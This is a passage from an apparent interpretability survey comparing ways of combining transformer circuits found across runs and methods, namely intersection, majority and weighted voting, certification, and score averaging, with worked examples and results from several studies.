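Earlier work on IOI described backup heads, which seem to take over when the main name movers are removed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its circuits differ from these backups by already being active in the normal model. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent backups are active in the normal model too.

They vary the strength λ of a component's signal. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it does not distinguish between the two answers, and at −1 it favours the opposite answer. They then measure the contribution of later components. A component that switched on in an emergency would contribute the same amount until the signal fell far enough, and then more. Instead, within this range, most contributions follow a nearly straight line:

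contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to it. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that it pushes against the signal. This push fades as the signal weakens, which looks like a repair. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach follow this law, and all seven are counterweights.

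An intersection can easily lose counterweights, because it drops anything that even one method misses. Counterweights are part of the model's normal computation, but a method that selects edges for helping the right answer may omit them. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting an activation to zero corresponds to a different λ on different prompts. Two runs that remove the same component may therefore weaken its signal by different amounts and reveal different backups.

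### When to use an intersection

Intersection suits a researcher who can tolerate missed edges but not false ones, such as one choosing a few edges for detailed manual study. Two or three methods that make different mistakes are better than 20 runs of one method. The researcher should choose the runs in advance and report how the intersection's size changes as each is added. If the size is still falling steeply at the last run, the final figure means little.

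The result supports the claim that every run selected these edges. If those edges can also perform the task alone, the researcher can add that they are sufficient under the type of ablation used. To call them necessary, the researcher must remove them from the full model, both one at a time and together, as the three-edge circuit shows.

An intersection never supports the claim that the edges outside it play no part. It drops interchangeable inputs whenever different runs include different ones, and every route that at least one method cannot detect. An empty intersection is not evidence that the model lacks a mechanism, because each run may have found a different working route.

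## Keeping what most runs find

Given n runs, a researcher can choose a number k and keep every edge that appears in at least k of them. Setting k = 1 gives the union, and setting k = n gives the intersection, which is the strictest option. Majority rule falls in between. Li and Subramani use the same kind of rule to build task circuits, but they count examples instead of runs.

In the worked example, requiring one or two votes keeps all seven edges, including the false one. Requiring three or four keeps A1-B1, A2-B1, B1-C and B2-C, and requiring five keeps only B1-C and B2-C. Majority rule therefore removes the false edge and keeps the gate at B1, which the intersection loses.

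But it also removes both edges into B2, the gate with two alternative inputs. When this circuit runs alone, B1 adds 1 to the output and B2 adds nothing, so C is 1 instead of 2 and faithfulness is 0.5. No value of k keeps the edges into B2 without also keeping the false edge, because all three edges have two votes each.

### How the circuit shrinks as k rises

The 330 Greater-Than circuits that Méloux and colleagues found by varying several settings at once show the whole range from union to intersection.

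| Share of circuits containing the edge | Number of edges |
|---|---|
| At least one circuit | 464 |
| At least 10 percent | 231 |
| At least 30 percent | 94 |
| More than 50 percent | 42 |
| More than 80 percent | 7 |
| Every circuit | 0 |

The number of edges keeps falling as k increases, so there seems to be no natural place to put the threshold. If these circuits consisted of one fixed mechanism plus random extra edges, the count would drop quickly at first and then stay level over a wide range of k. Reporting only the majority circuit of 42 edges hides that a slightly different k would have given a noticeably different circuit. It is better to report the number of edges at every k, as in this table.

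### What three independent methods could achieve

A calculation with invented numbers shows how well voting works in good conditions. Suppose 650 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, or 2 percent, belong to the true circuit. Each of three methods finds any given true edge with probability 0.7 and wrongly reports any given false edge with probability 0.01, independently across methods and edges. Recall is the share of true edges that a circuit contains, and precision is the share of the circuit's edges that are true.

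One method finds 0.7 × 650 = 455 true edges. It also wrongly returns 1 percent of the 31,841 false edges, or about 318. Its precision is therefore 455 / 773, or 0.59.

An edge enters the majority circuit if at least two of the three methods find it. The probability of this is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784 for a true edge and 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003 for a false one.

| Rule | True edges kept | False edges kept | Precision | Recall |
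|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 455 | 318 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Union | 632 | 946 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Majority | 510 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Intersection | 223 | 0.03 | nearly 1 | 0.34 |

The majority circuit beats a single method on both measures. The intersection is only slightly more precise than the majority circuit and keeps fewer than half of its true edges. Most of the improvement comes from the second vote. Of the edges with exactly one vote, 123 are true and 936 are false, so such an edge has a 12 percent chance of being true, compared with 97 percent for an edge with exactly two votes.

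Voting improves recall only if each method finds a true edge more often than it misses it. If the probability of finding one were 0.4 instead of 0.7, adding methods would lower recall, to 0.35 for the majority of three and 0.32 for the majority of five.

A good average can hide this problem. Suppose each method finds half of the true edges with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but the recall of the majority circuit is only 0.71, because voting makes the easy edges almost certain to appear and the hard ones slightly less likely to.

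The errors of related methods are often not independent, so a precision of 0.98 is a best case.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared different values of k on real circuits. In their task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. It must continue with the target. The researchers could change the words without changing the task.

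They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. They added a fifth condition, the control, with words sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each condition they generated three datasets, or draws, and ran ACDC on each. They did this for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 draws). They chose ACDC's threshold once for each model, using the control condition, so differences between bands do not come from separate tuning.

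The table compares the average accuracy of a full circuit with the accuracy of the edges that all five conditions share. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two closes when an edge needs to appear in only three conditions. A value above 100 percent means these edges were more accurate than the average full circuit.

| Model | Full circuit | Edges in all five | Share of accuracy kept | Gap closed by edges in at least three |
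|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.42 | 0.30 | 71% | 99.3% |
| 160M | 0.92 | 0.62 | 67% | 100.9% |
| 410M | 0.96 | 0.51 | 53% | 100.9% |
| 1B | 0.93 | 0.42 | 45% | 105.3% |
| 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 14% | 105.5% |

The researchers base their conclusion on the four larger models, because the smallest often fails the task even when intact. In those four, the intersection loses between a third and six sevenths of the circuit's accuracy, and the majority circuit loses none.

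Arithmetic explains much of the contrast. If each run finds a necessary edge with 90 percent probability, the edge appears in all five runs only 59 percent of the time, but in at least three of them 99 percent of the time. A copying circuit needs many such edges, so the intersection is very likely to omit at least one and break the circuit.

The edges that majority rule removes also look like borderline cases. The researchers ranked all the edges in each model by EAP-IG score and checked whether each one was high enough to be included in a circuit the same size as ACDC's. Between 59 and 84 percent of the edges found in only one condition fell outside this cut-off, while edges found in all five conditions typically ranked well inside it. Repeated draws gave similar results. About 1 percent of the edges found in only one condition appeared in all three draws, compared with 57 to 82 percent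 of the edges found in all five conditions.

The result held on a second task, where the model must choose "is" or "are" to match the subject when a nearer noun has the opposite number. The majority circuits built from another 75 circuits had 28 to 367 edges and, on average, 99.6 to 103.8 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. The intersection again did much worse.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend voting across draws, keeping edges found in at least two of three draws. For models with a billion parameters or more, they advise at least five draws. Voting across draws has less support than voting across conditions. The main text attributes a gain of about 5 percentage points in accuracy to majority voting across draws, but a summary table attributes the same gain to the union of the draws. The union includes every edge that the majority vote rejects, so the figure can't support both.

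### Did all the conditions use the same mechanism?

Voting across conditions makes sense only if the model handles them all the same way, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other conditions. In the four larger models, the circuits averaged 88 to 96 percent accuracy on their own condition and 86 to 95 percent on the others.

The averages hide an asymmetry between rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72 percent on rare words. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. On the second task, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

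Another test started with the edges common to all five conditions and added one condition's own edges. This raised accuracy on that condition by 0.12 in the smallest model and by 0.76 in the largest. The added edges produced 81 to 97 percent of that gain on the other conditions, so they were evidently not specialised for one condition.

According to the paper, the added edges were those found in only one condition. But the gain in each model equals the gap between the common edges and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test therefore probably added every edge outside the common ones, including those found in three or four conditions. If so, it is good evidence that the circuits as a whole are interchangeable, but weak evidence about the edges found in only one condition.

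The added edges helped their own condition slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029. The researchers suspect that the type of ablation caused this difference, because it was no longer statistically significant when they replaced activations with averages. But with averages, the difference in the three largest models was bigger, at about 0.05 to 0.07, so the lack of significance is not strong evidence that it had disappeared.

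The researchers also copied the internal state at the final position from one prompt into another in the full models. In models of 160 million parameters or more, the output followed the copied state at least 94 percent of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The copying worked best in the last few layers, where the state already contains the answer, so the result shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way but shows less about how the model finds it.

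### A case with two known mechanisms

To check that these tests can detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where two exist. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy what followed it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

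Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised table, while disabling the MLP blocks impaired the table but not copying. The researchers therefore knew, before they looked for circuits, that the two rules relied on different parts of the network in these six models.

ACDC then found clearly different circuits in all six models. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between two circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. A circuit for one rule scored 58 percent on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would score 50 percent. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

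The transfer tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in a small model with a sharp division between them. In the same case, a careless majority vote over three runs on copying prompts and two on table prompts would return roughly the copying circuit and remove most of what the table depends on.

### Votes within one method and votes across methods

All the votes in this study come from runs of a single method, ACDC, across different inputs and draws, so no value of k could reveal a structure that ACDC can't detect. The success of majority rule here is evidence that it removes noise from ACDC's results, but not that a majority of different methods would find the right circuit.

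Bayat Makou and colleagues did measure how much a second method disagrees, by comparing ACDC with EAP-IG at equal circuit sizes. The two methods' circuits shared 75 percent of their edges in the smallest model (an overlap index of 0.60) and 44 percent in the largest (0.28).

Both values are well above chance, which is about 0.18 in the smallest model, where circuits contain nearly a third of all edges, and 0.014 in the largest. The largest model's value is also less alarming given that two ACDC circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.39.

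Voting between these two methods would still be awkward, because it could only produce the union or the intersection of their circuits. Adding a third method would allow a majority vote, but that vote would weight all methods equally, even though EAP-IG's circuits performed far worse than ACDC's at the same size.

### When a stricter threshold does as well

Parekh applies a k-of-n rule to different cut-offs on a single graph of scores and reaches a different conclusion about k. Edges that appear under every setting are core, those that appear under at least half but not all are contingent, and the rest count as noise. Parekh then used an automatic rule to select the highest threshold whose circuit came within 0.02 of the best single setting. The result was the intersection on every prompt.

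Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges could perform the task, while the study of this rule measured the share of total edge weight that the circuit retained. Edges that survive every cut-off tend to have the largest weights, so the intersection was almost certain to do well on that measure. With three nested settings, the contingent edges still accounted for 45 percent of the total influence, and the correlation between an edge's share of votes and the estimated effect of removing it was only 0.29. The result gives little reason to prefer the intersection when the runs differ in more than their cut-offs.

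### Votes that come with a guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses voting to prove that small changes to the prompts can't reverse a decision about an edge. Counting votes alone doesn't show how easily the outcome could change.

Their procedure runs one discovery method 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the same prompts, made by deleting each prompt with a fixed probability. An edge's vote share is the fraction of the resulting circuits that contain it. The procedure certifies an edge "in" if this share is above a threshold τ, and "out" if the share of circuits without it is above τ. Otherwise it abstains, and the final circuit omits the edge. With τ at 0.95, an edge found in 97 percent of the circuits is certified in, an edge found in 2 percent is certified out, and an edge found in 60 percent gets no decision, although majority rule would keep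 it.

The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the set of prompts, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. This number is called the radius:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log(p) ⌋

Here p is the probability of deleting each prompt, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the formula gives log(0.55) / log(0.9) = 5.67, so the radius is 5.

Added prompts are the simplest case. If someone adds five, a random subset omits all of them with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and the method then runs on a subset that could have been drawn before the additions. The additions can therefore affect at most 41 percent of subsets. An edge with a vote share above 0.95 can fall to about 0.54 at worst, which is still a majority. A sixth addition could affect 47 percent of subsets and lower the share to 0.48.

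The theorem states that a certified decision stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side. With the same numbers, an edge whose share fell to 0.54 would still have most of the votes, but the procedure would abstain on that edge if repeated with τ at 0.95.

### How the certified circuits performed

For language, Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. On IOI, the ordinary circuit needed 30 percent of the model's edges to reach 100 percent accuracy, and the certified circuit needed 12.9 percent. On a harder version of IOI, the size fell from 20 to 12.5 percent, and on Greater-Than from 4 to 1 percent, with accuracy still at 100 percent. On prompts with added distractions, the certified circuit for the harder IOI task scored 91 percent, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary circuit of about the same size.

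These experiments used deletion probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, which give radii from 8 to 59. The larger radii deserve caution because each task had only 100 prompts for finding circuits. With a deletion probability of 0.99, a subset contains one prompt on average, and about 37 percent of subsets contain none. The votes then come mostly from circuits for one or two prompts, and the certificates depend heavily on how the procedure treats an empty subset.

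The gains were greater for image models, where the circuits consist of neurons. For ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, the certified circuits were 95 percent accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 83 percent for circuits from the underlying method, and used about half as many neurons. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were 94 percent accurate, compared with 7 percent for the full model.

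A circuit that outperforms its model by 87 points does not reproduce the model's behaviour. The measure also tests the circuit for a class only on images of that class, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

This matters for choosing k because Anani and colleagues also compared certification with ordinary majority rule on the same 1,000 subsets, and certification did better on all five sets of images. They conclude that neurons with divided votes are often misleading, such as those that respond to hands and wrists in the circuit for digital watches. They may be right, but the comparison uses the same measure, which can give a circuit a higher score for favouring one class. The comparison does not outweigh the evidence from the copying task, where the stricter rule broke the circuit.

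Certification is fast if the method scores each example separately and then averages the scores. The researchers can store the scores and average a different selection each time, so on the image classifier 1,000 subsets took only 2.4 times as long as a single circuit. ACDC can't reuse stored scores this way because it searches step by step. A single ACDC run took Bayat Makou and colleagues up to 3.5 hours, so 1,000 runs could take up to 3,500 hours.

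### Why the guarantee stops at the dataset

The proof holds for any discovery method, but the method must stay the same throughout. In the worked example, EAP with noising gives the two edges into B2 a score of zero. If it does so on every prompt, their vote share is zero in every set of subsets, and the procedure certifies both edges as out, which is stable but wrong. If the misleading gradient on A5-C also appears on every prompt, the procedure makes another stable error by certifying that false edge as in.

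A certificate of "out" therefore means only that this method would still reject the edge after a few changes to the prompts. The model may still use the edge. Abstentions are more informative in one respect, because they identify edges whose selection depends on the choice of prompts. Those edges may be noise or part of a mechanism that the model uses only on some prompts.

A researcher could extend the guarantee to a combined circuit by treating the combination as one method. For each subset of prompts, they would run three methods and take their majority circuit, then count votes across these majority circuits. The proof would apply unchanged and would show that the combined result is stable when the prompts change, but errors common to most of the methods would remain. This extension appears untested.

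### Consistent signs and connected circuits

An edge can appear in every run and still have an uncertain role. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* calculates EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples and finds that 9.1 percent of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI have a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure is 6.5 percent.

The paper's filter calculates a confidence interval for each edge's average score:

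average ± 1.96 · (standard deviation / √10)

The multiplier 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. An edge with a positive average stays only if its whole interval lies above a chosen threshold, and an edge with a negative average stays only if its whole interval lies below the negative of that threshold. Unlike a vote, this filter accounts for the size of the scores as well as how often they agree.

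Whether the filter helps depends on the aim. One of the benchmark's measures gives a circuit a higher score the better it performs the task, even if it outperforms the model. The filter improved this score for all six combinations of model and task in the validation data. The other measure is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, which the filter increased for four of the six combinations. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Removing unstable edges can therefore give a circuit that performs well but no longer behaves like the model.

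The paper also replaces greedy selection with an integer program, a method that finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. It selects up to a set number of edges to maximize their total score. Every node in the circuit except the input must have an incoming edge, and every node except the output must have an outgoing one. In a graph without loops, these constraints put every selected edge on a path from input to output.

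The program raised total scores substantially but improved faithfulness only slightly. On the test data, the best combinations of the paper's techniques beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases on each measure. The paper suggests that the scores themselves are the main limitation. The program also becomes slow on large graphs.

The program's constraints could still fix dead ends, a common fault of majority circuits. One untested option is to score each edge by its vote share minus one half. Edges with a majority then have positive scores, and the program includes an edge without a majority only if it connects others whose scores more than offset its own.

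In the worked example, B2-C has all five votes and a score of 0.5, but it needs an edge into B2. A3-B2 and A4-B2 each have two votes and a score of −0.1, so the program includes one of them to keep B2-C. The false edge also scores −0.1 but connects nothing, so the program leaves it out. The result contains five of the six true edges and reproduces the behaviour perfectly. It is still incomplete, because the program chooses between the two inputs to B2 arbitrarily and doesn't show that the other would work just as well.

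## Weighted votes and averaged scores

In the worked example, a simple vote count can't separate the two true edges into B2 from the false edge A5-C. Weighting the runs can break this tie, because both votes for the false edge come from duplicate runs. An edge's support is the total weight of the runs that contain it, divided by the total weight of all runs. The researcher keeps every edge whose support reaches a threshold.

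### Equal shares for each family of methods

One option is to give each family of related methods one vote and divide it equally among the family's runs. This matters most when one family has many members. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with thirteen discovery algorithms in four families, ten of them in the EAP family. One vote per algorithm would give the EAP family 77 percent of the votes, while one vote per family gives it 25 percent, or 2.5 percent for each EAP variant.

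However, the library's families don't always group methods by the errors they share. RelP is in the EAP family, but Li and Subramani found that its component circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 with EAP-IG's. ACDC and EAP are in different families, yet both depend on the choice of altered input. The other two families, a learned mask called IBCircuit and a decomposition method called CD-T, use only the normal input, so they can't share errors from that choice.

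The table shows how different ways of sharing the votes change the support for each edge in the worked example.

| How the runs share votes | A1-B1, A2-B1 | A3-B2, A4-B2 | B1-C, B2-C | A5-C (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per run | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| One vote per algorithm | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| One vote for the two duplicates together | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| One vote per direction of patching | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

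In the last row, each of the four noising runs gets a quarter of a vote and the denoising run gets a full vote. A3-B2 appears in one noising run and in the denoising run, so its support is 1.25 out of 2, or 0.625. A threshold of "at least half" recovers the true circuit exactly, but "more than half" drops A1-B1 and A2-B1, the inputs to the gate that needs both of them.

This success proves little, because choosing these weights required knowing the blind spots in advance. The weights also give the denoising run half of the votes, which is enough by itself to get any edge past the threshold. If A5-C had appeared in that run but not in the noising runs, this false edge would have had a support of 0.5, the same as A1-B1 and A2-B1.

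Merging only the duplicates requires less knowledge, since the outputs show that the two runs returned the same circuit. It also recovers the true circuit with a threshold of at least half. All three groupings rank the false edge below every true one, but one vote per algorithm recovers the true circuit only if the threshold is between 0.22 and 0.44. A researcher who didn't know the true circuit would have no reason to choose that range.

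### The log-odds weight

If we know how accurate each voter is, we can derive the best weights. Suppose a voter is right with probability p whether or not the edge is real, the voters make independent errors, and the edge is as likely to be real as not. A "yes" from this voter is then p / (1 − p) times as likely if the edge is real as if it isn't. A "no" is evidence of the same strength in the other direction. Because the errors are independent, we can multiply these ratios across voters, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each voter therefore adds or subtracts

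w = log( p / (1 − p) )

and the edge is more likely to be real than not if the total is positive. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush and show that no other rule has a lower probability of error under these assumptions. A voter who guesses at random has a weight of zero.

For example, voters who are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote is right 90 percent of the time. A simple majority would be right only 79 percent of the time.

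A single accuracy figure is misleading for circuits, because most edges are false. If 2 percent of edges are true, a method that always returns an empty circuit is 98 percent accurate. We therefore need two figures for each method, its sensitivity s (the probability that it reports a true edge) and its false positive rate f (the probability that it reports a false one). The total for each edge starts at the log-odds that a random edge is true. Each method that reports the edge adds log(s / f), and each method that omits it adds log((1 − s) / (1 − f)), which is usually negative.

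In the earlier calculation with three methods, s was 0.7, f was 0.01 and 2 percent of edges were true. The total starts at −3.89, each report adds 4.25 and each omission subtracts 1.19. An edge that one method reports ends at −2.03, a probability of 12 percent, as before. But if one of the methods reports false edges only a tenth as often, its reports add 6.55, and an edge that only this method finds ends at 0.27, or 57 percent. A weighted vote can therefore keep a single-method edge that majority rule would reject.

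A method has a blind spot for a kind of edge if it is equally likely to report such an edge whether or not the edge is real. In that case s equals f, so the method's omission of the edge adds log 1, which is zero. Using one average sensitivity for all edges would wrongly count the omission as evidence against the edge.

### Where the accuracy figures could come from

Measuring accuracy requires models with known circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so they use InterpBench, a set of transformers with circuits known by construction. In most cases, software compiles a short program into transformer weights, and researchers then train a new transformer to perform the same computation with more natural weights.

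A researcher could measure s and f for each method on these models, at the circuit size used in the study, but would have to assume that the values carry over to a real language model. Tan and colleagues train a neural network on known circuits to predict which edges are true. On 16 unseen cases, the median probability that a true edge outranked a false one was 0.946. They limit their conclusions to constructed models of this kind.

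Small tests can also produce infinite weights, because a voter who gets every question right has an estimated accuracy of 1. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight for such cases, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding voter.

Researchers can also base weights on performance. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (2026) combines causal graphs and weights each one by the probability it gives to held-out data. The closest equivalent for circuits is faithfulness on new prompts. In the comparison by Bayat Makou and colleagues, weighting by faithfulness would have given EAP-IG's circuits very little weight, because they performed far worse than ACDC's.

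Researchers can use faithfulness scores to eliminate poor circuits, but not to choose between good ones. The 40 IOI circuits from the repeated searches in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* share few edges, but all score at least 98.8 percent, so they would get almost equal weights. The weights would also depend on how researchers ablate the parts of the model outside the circuit. Seth and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

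### The cost of dependence

If three independent voters are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. Three copies of one voter are always right or wrong together, so their majority is right only 70 percent of the time. Their votes are also always unanimous, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

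The effect on edges can be larger. In the calculation with three independent methods, an edge with exactly two votes had a 97 percent chance of being true. If the two methods that report it are copies of each other, the chance is 30 percent.

Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, discuss the same problem for algorithms that infer cause and effect from data. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Tench and Demeester argue that adding algorithms can't be expected to achieve this in practice, even if each one is competent.

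*Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) proves a guarantee for weighted votes on edges, but also assumes independent votes. One feature of its rule would be useful for circuits, where some methods can't test some edges. With m votes, the share in favour must exceed

t / (1 − e^(−λm))

where t is the basic threshold and λ controls how quickly the extra requirement disappears. If both are 0.5, an edge with three voters needs 64 percent support and an edge with ten needs just over 50 percent.

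### Estimating error rates without known answers

Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each voter's accuracy from the votes alone. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they aimed in their 1979 paper to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. For circuits, each method would be a voter and each edge would be a question.

The procedure can start by treating the majority circuit as correct and estimating each method's sensitivity and false-report rate against it. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each edge is real, as in the log-odds vote. It re-estimates the rates from these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the values stop changing.

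This can work because independent voters agree more often when they are accurate. If two voters have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on true and false edges alike, then

2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three voters give three such equations, one for each pair, which are enough to solve for the three accuracies. For example, independent voters who are each right 70 percent of the time agree on 58 percent of questions, so the left side of each equation is 0.16. Solving the equations gives 2p − 1 = 0.4, or 70 percent accuracy, for each voter.

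If the second voter is instead a copy of the first, the two agree on every question, so the left side for that pair is 1, while the other two pairs still give 0.16. The equations then imply that the copies are 100 percent accurate and the independent voter is 58 percent accurate. The weighted vote would follow the copies every time and treat their answers as certain, although they are wrong 30 percent of the time.

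Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) address this in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* by assuming that related voters share a hidden source. Their method groups the voters by their patterns of agreement, estimates the answer of each group's source, and then combines those answers. They tested it on programs for detecting cancer mutations in DNA, using three data sets with known answers.

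| Error rate, percent | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Simple majority | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Weights that assume independence | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Weights that allow for groups | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The independent model's error rates did not change when it was given the programs' true accuracies, so its remaining disadvantage came from its assumption that the programs were independent. Even the grouped version did worse than the best single program on the second data set, though nobody would know in advance which program was best.

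These data sets had about a hundred programs, whereas a circuit study may have only four or five methods. That is too few to detect groups reliably, so it makes more sense for the researcher to specify them. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes two extensions of the Dawid-Skene model. Snorkel infers which voters are related, while FlyingSquid requires the user to specify this. In a circuit study, the researcher could define the groups by listing the formulas, prompts and starting values that runs share.

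Grouping doesn't remove the assumption, also pointed out by Jaffe and colleagues, that every question is equally difficult. EAP with noising finds both edges into B1 and neither edge into B2, so no single error rate describes it. In the worked example, the denoising run finds only two of the majority circuit's four edges and reports two of the three edges outside it. The run looks worse than random guessing, so its reports would count slightly against an edge. The procedure would then rule out A3-B2 and A4-B2 completely, because each is missing from noising runs that appear never to miss a true edge.

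Seven edges are far too few for a reliable estimate. More edges would not solve the problem, because the procedure learns from agreement between runs, and most of the runs miss the same things.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

Averaging uses the size of each score, which a vote discards. In the worked example, patching A1-B1 changes the output by 1 with noising and by 0 with denoising. Patching A3-B2 has the reverse effects, and patching B1-C changes the output by 1 in both directions. The mean gives the four input edges a score of 0.5 and B1-C a score of 1. The minimum, which corresponds to an intersection, gives the input edges a score of 0. The maximum, which corresponds to a union, gives every true edge a score of 1, but it would also give a high score to any false edge that one method overrates.

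Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a score that can behave like either the minimum or the mean:

score = −τ · log( e^(−N/τ) + e^(−D/τ) )

N is the effect with noising, D is the effect with denoising, and τ is a setting. When τ is very small, the score is close to the smaller of N and D. When τ is large, the score is close to their mean minus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

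A small τ would reject the inputs to both gates if the researcher scored each edge alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead score sets of attention heads. In the worked example, this would mean altering A1 and A2 together, which would have an effect of 1 in both directions, so the pair would be detected even using the minimum.

### What averaging achieved on the benchmark

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested averaging on IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, and on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. They combined scores from plain EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends the inputs and one that blends the activations. The plain mean did better than a weighted mean, the maximum or the minimum, but the paper gives no figures for those three.

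They also trained Edge Pruning from a starting point based on EAP-IG's scores and averaged the result with the three EAP variants. The table shows results on the private test set for the benchmark's two measures, performance (higher is better) and distance from perfect faithfulness (lower is better).

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Mean performance | Mean distance |
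|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three EAP variants left the mean performance score unchanged and lowered the multiple-choice score from 1.15 to 0.79, although the paper describes the gains from averaging as consistent. On the public test set, the mean rose from 1.55 to 1.63, but the multiple-choice score also fell. Each multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so small differences on that task are weak evidence.

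Adding Edge Pruning raised the mean to 1.83, but Edge Pruning alone had reached 1.75, so averaging accounts for only a third of the gain over EAP-IG. No combination reduced the mean distance on the private set.

This is also a weak test of combining independent methods, because three of the four are variants of EAP and the fourth takes its starting point, and sometimes its signs, from EAP-IG. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights may not make the best use of the methods, and suggest trying adaptive weights and more varied methods.

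Arad and colleagues compared all the entries and call ensembles "quite effective", but they find no clear winner because the best method depends on the measure. Their comparison makes the ensembles look better than the table above does, because the EAP-IG figures they list as private results match Mondorf and colleagues' public ones. On the multiple-choice task, the four-method average appears to halve the distance, from 0.08 to 0.04. With the private baseline, the distance falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

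Work from 2026 has not settled whether combining different circuit methods helps. Seth and colleagues' library lets users check one method's circuit against another's, but it does not merge the two. Parekh combined circuits made by applying different cut-offs to a single set of scores, and also tried weighting each edge by its vote share multiplied by its influence. The weighted version beat the strict intersection on only 7 of 50 prompts in Gemma and 2 of 20 in Llama.

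Researchers outside interpretability have gone further in combining methods. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (Gupta and De, 2026) averages the scores of eleven statistical methods to rank possible causes of an outcome, with equal weights by default. In its main simulation, the five highest-ranked pairs of cause and outcome were always real. A well-chosen single method sometimes did better than the average, but no method was best in every case. Gupta and De recommend averaging mainly because it avoids choosing a method in advance.

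### Why a high score does not show that a mechanism is real

At a mean performance score of 1.83, the circuits' margin in favor of the right answer is 83 percent larger than the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. Such circuits probably omit components that reduce this margin, so they are useful for performing the task but not for explaining the model.

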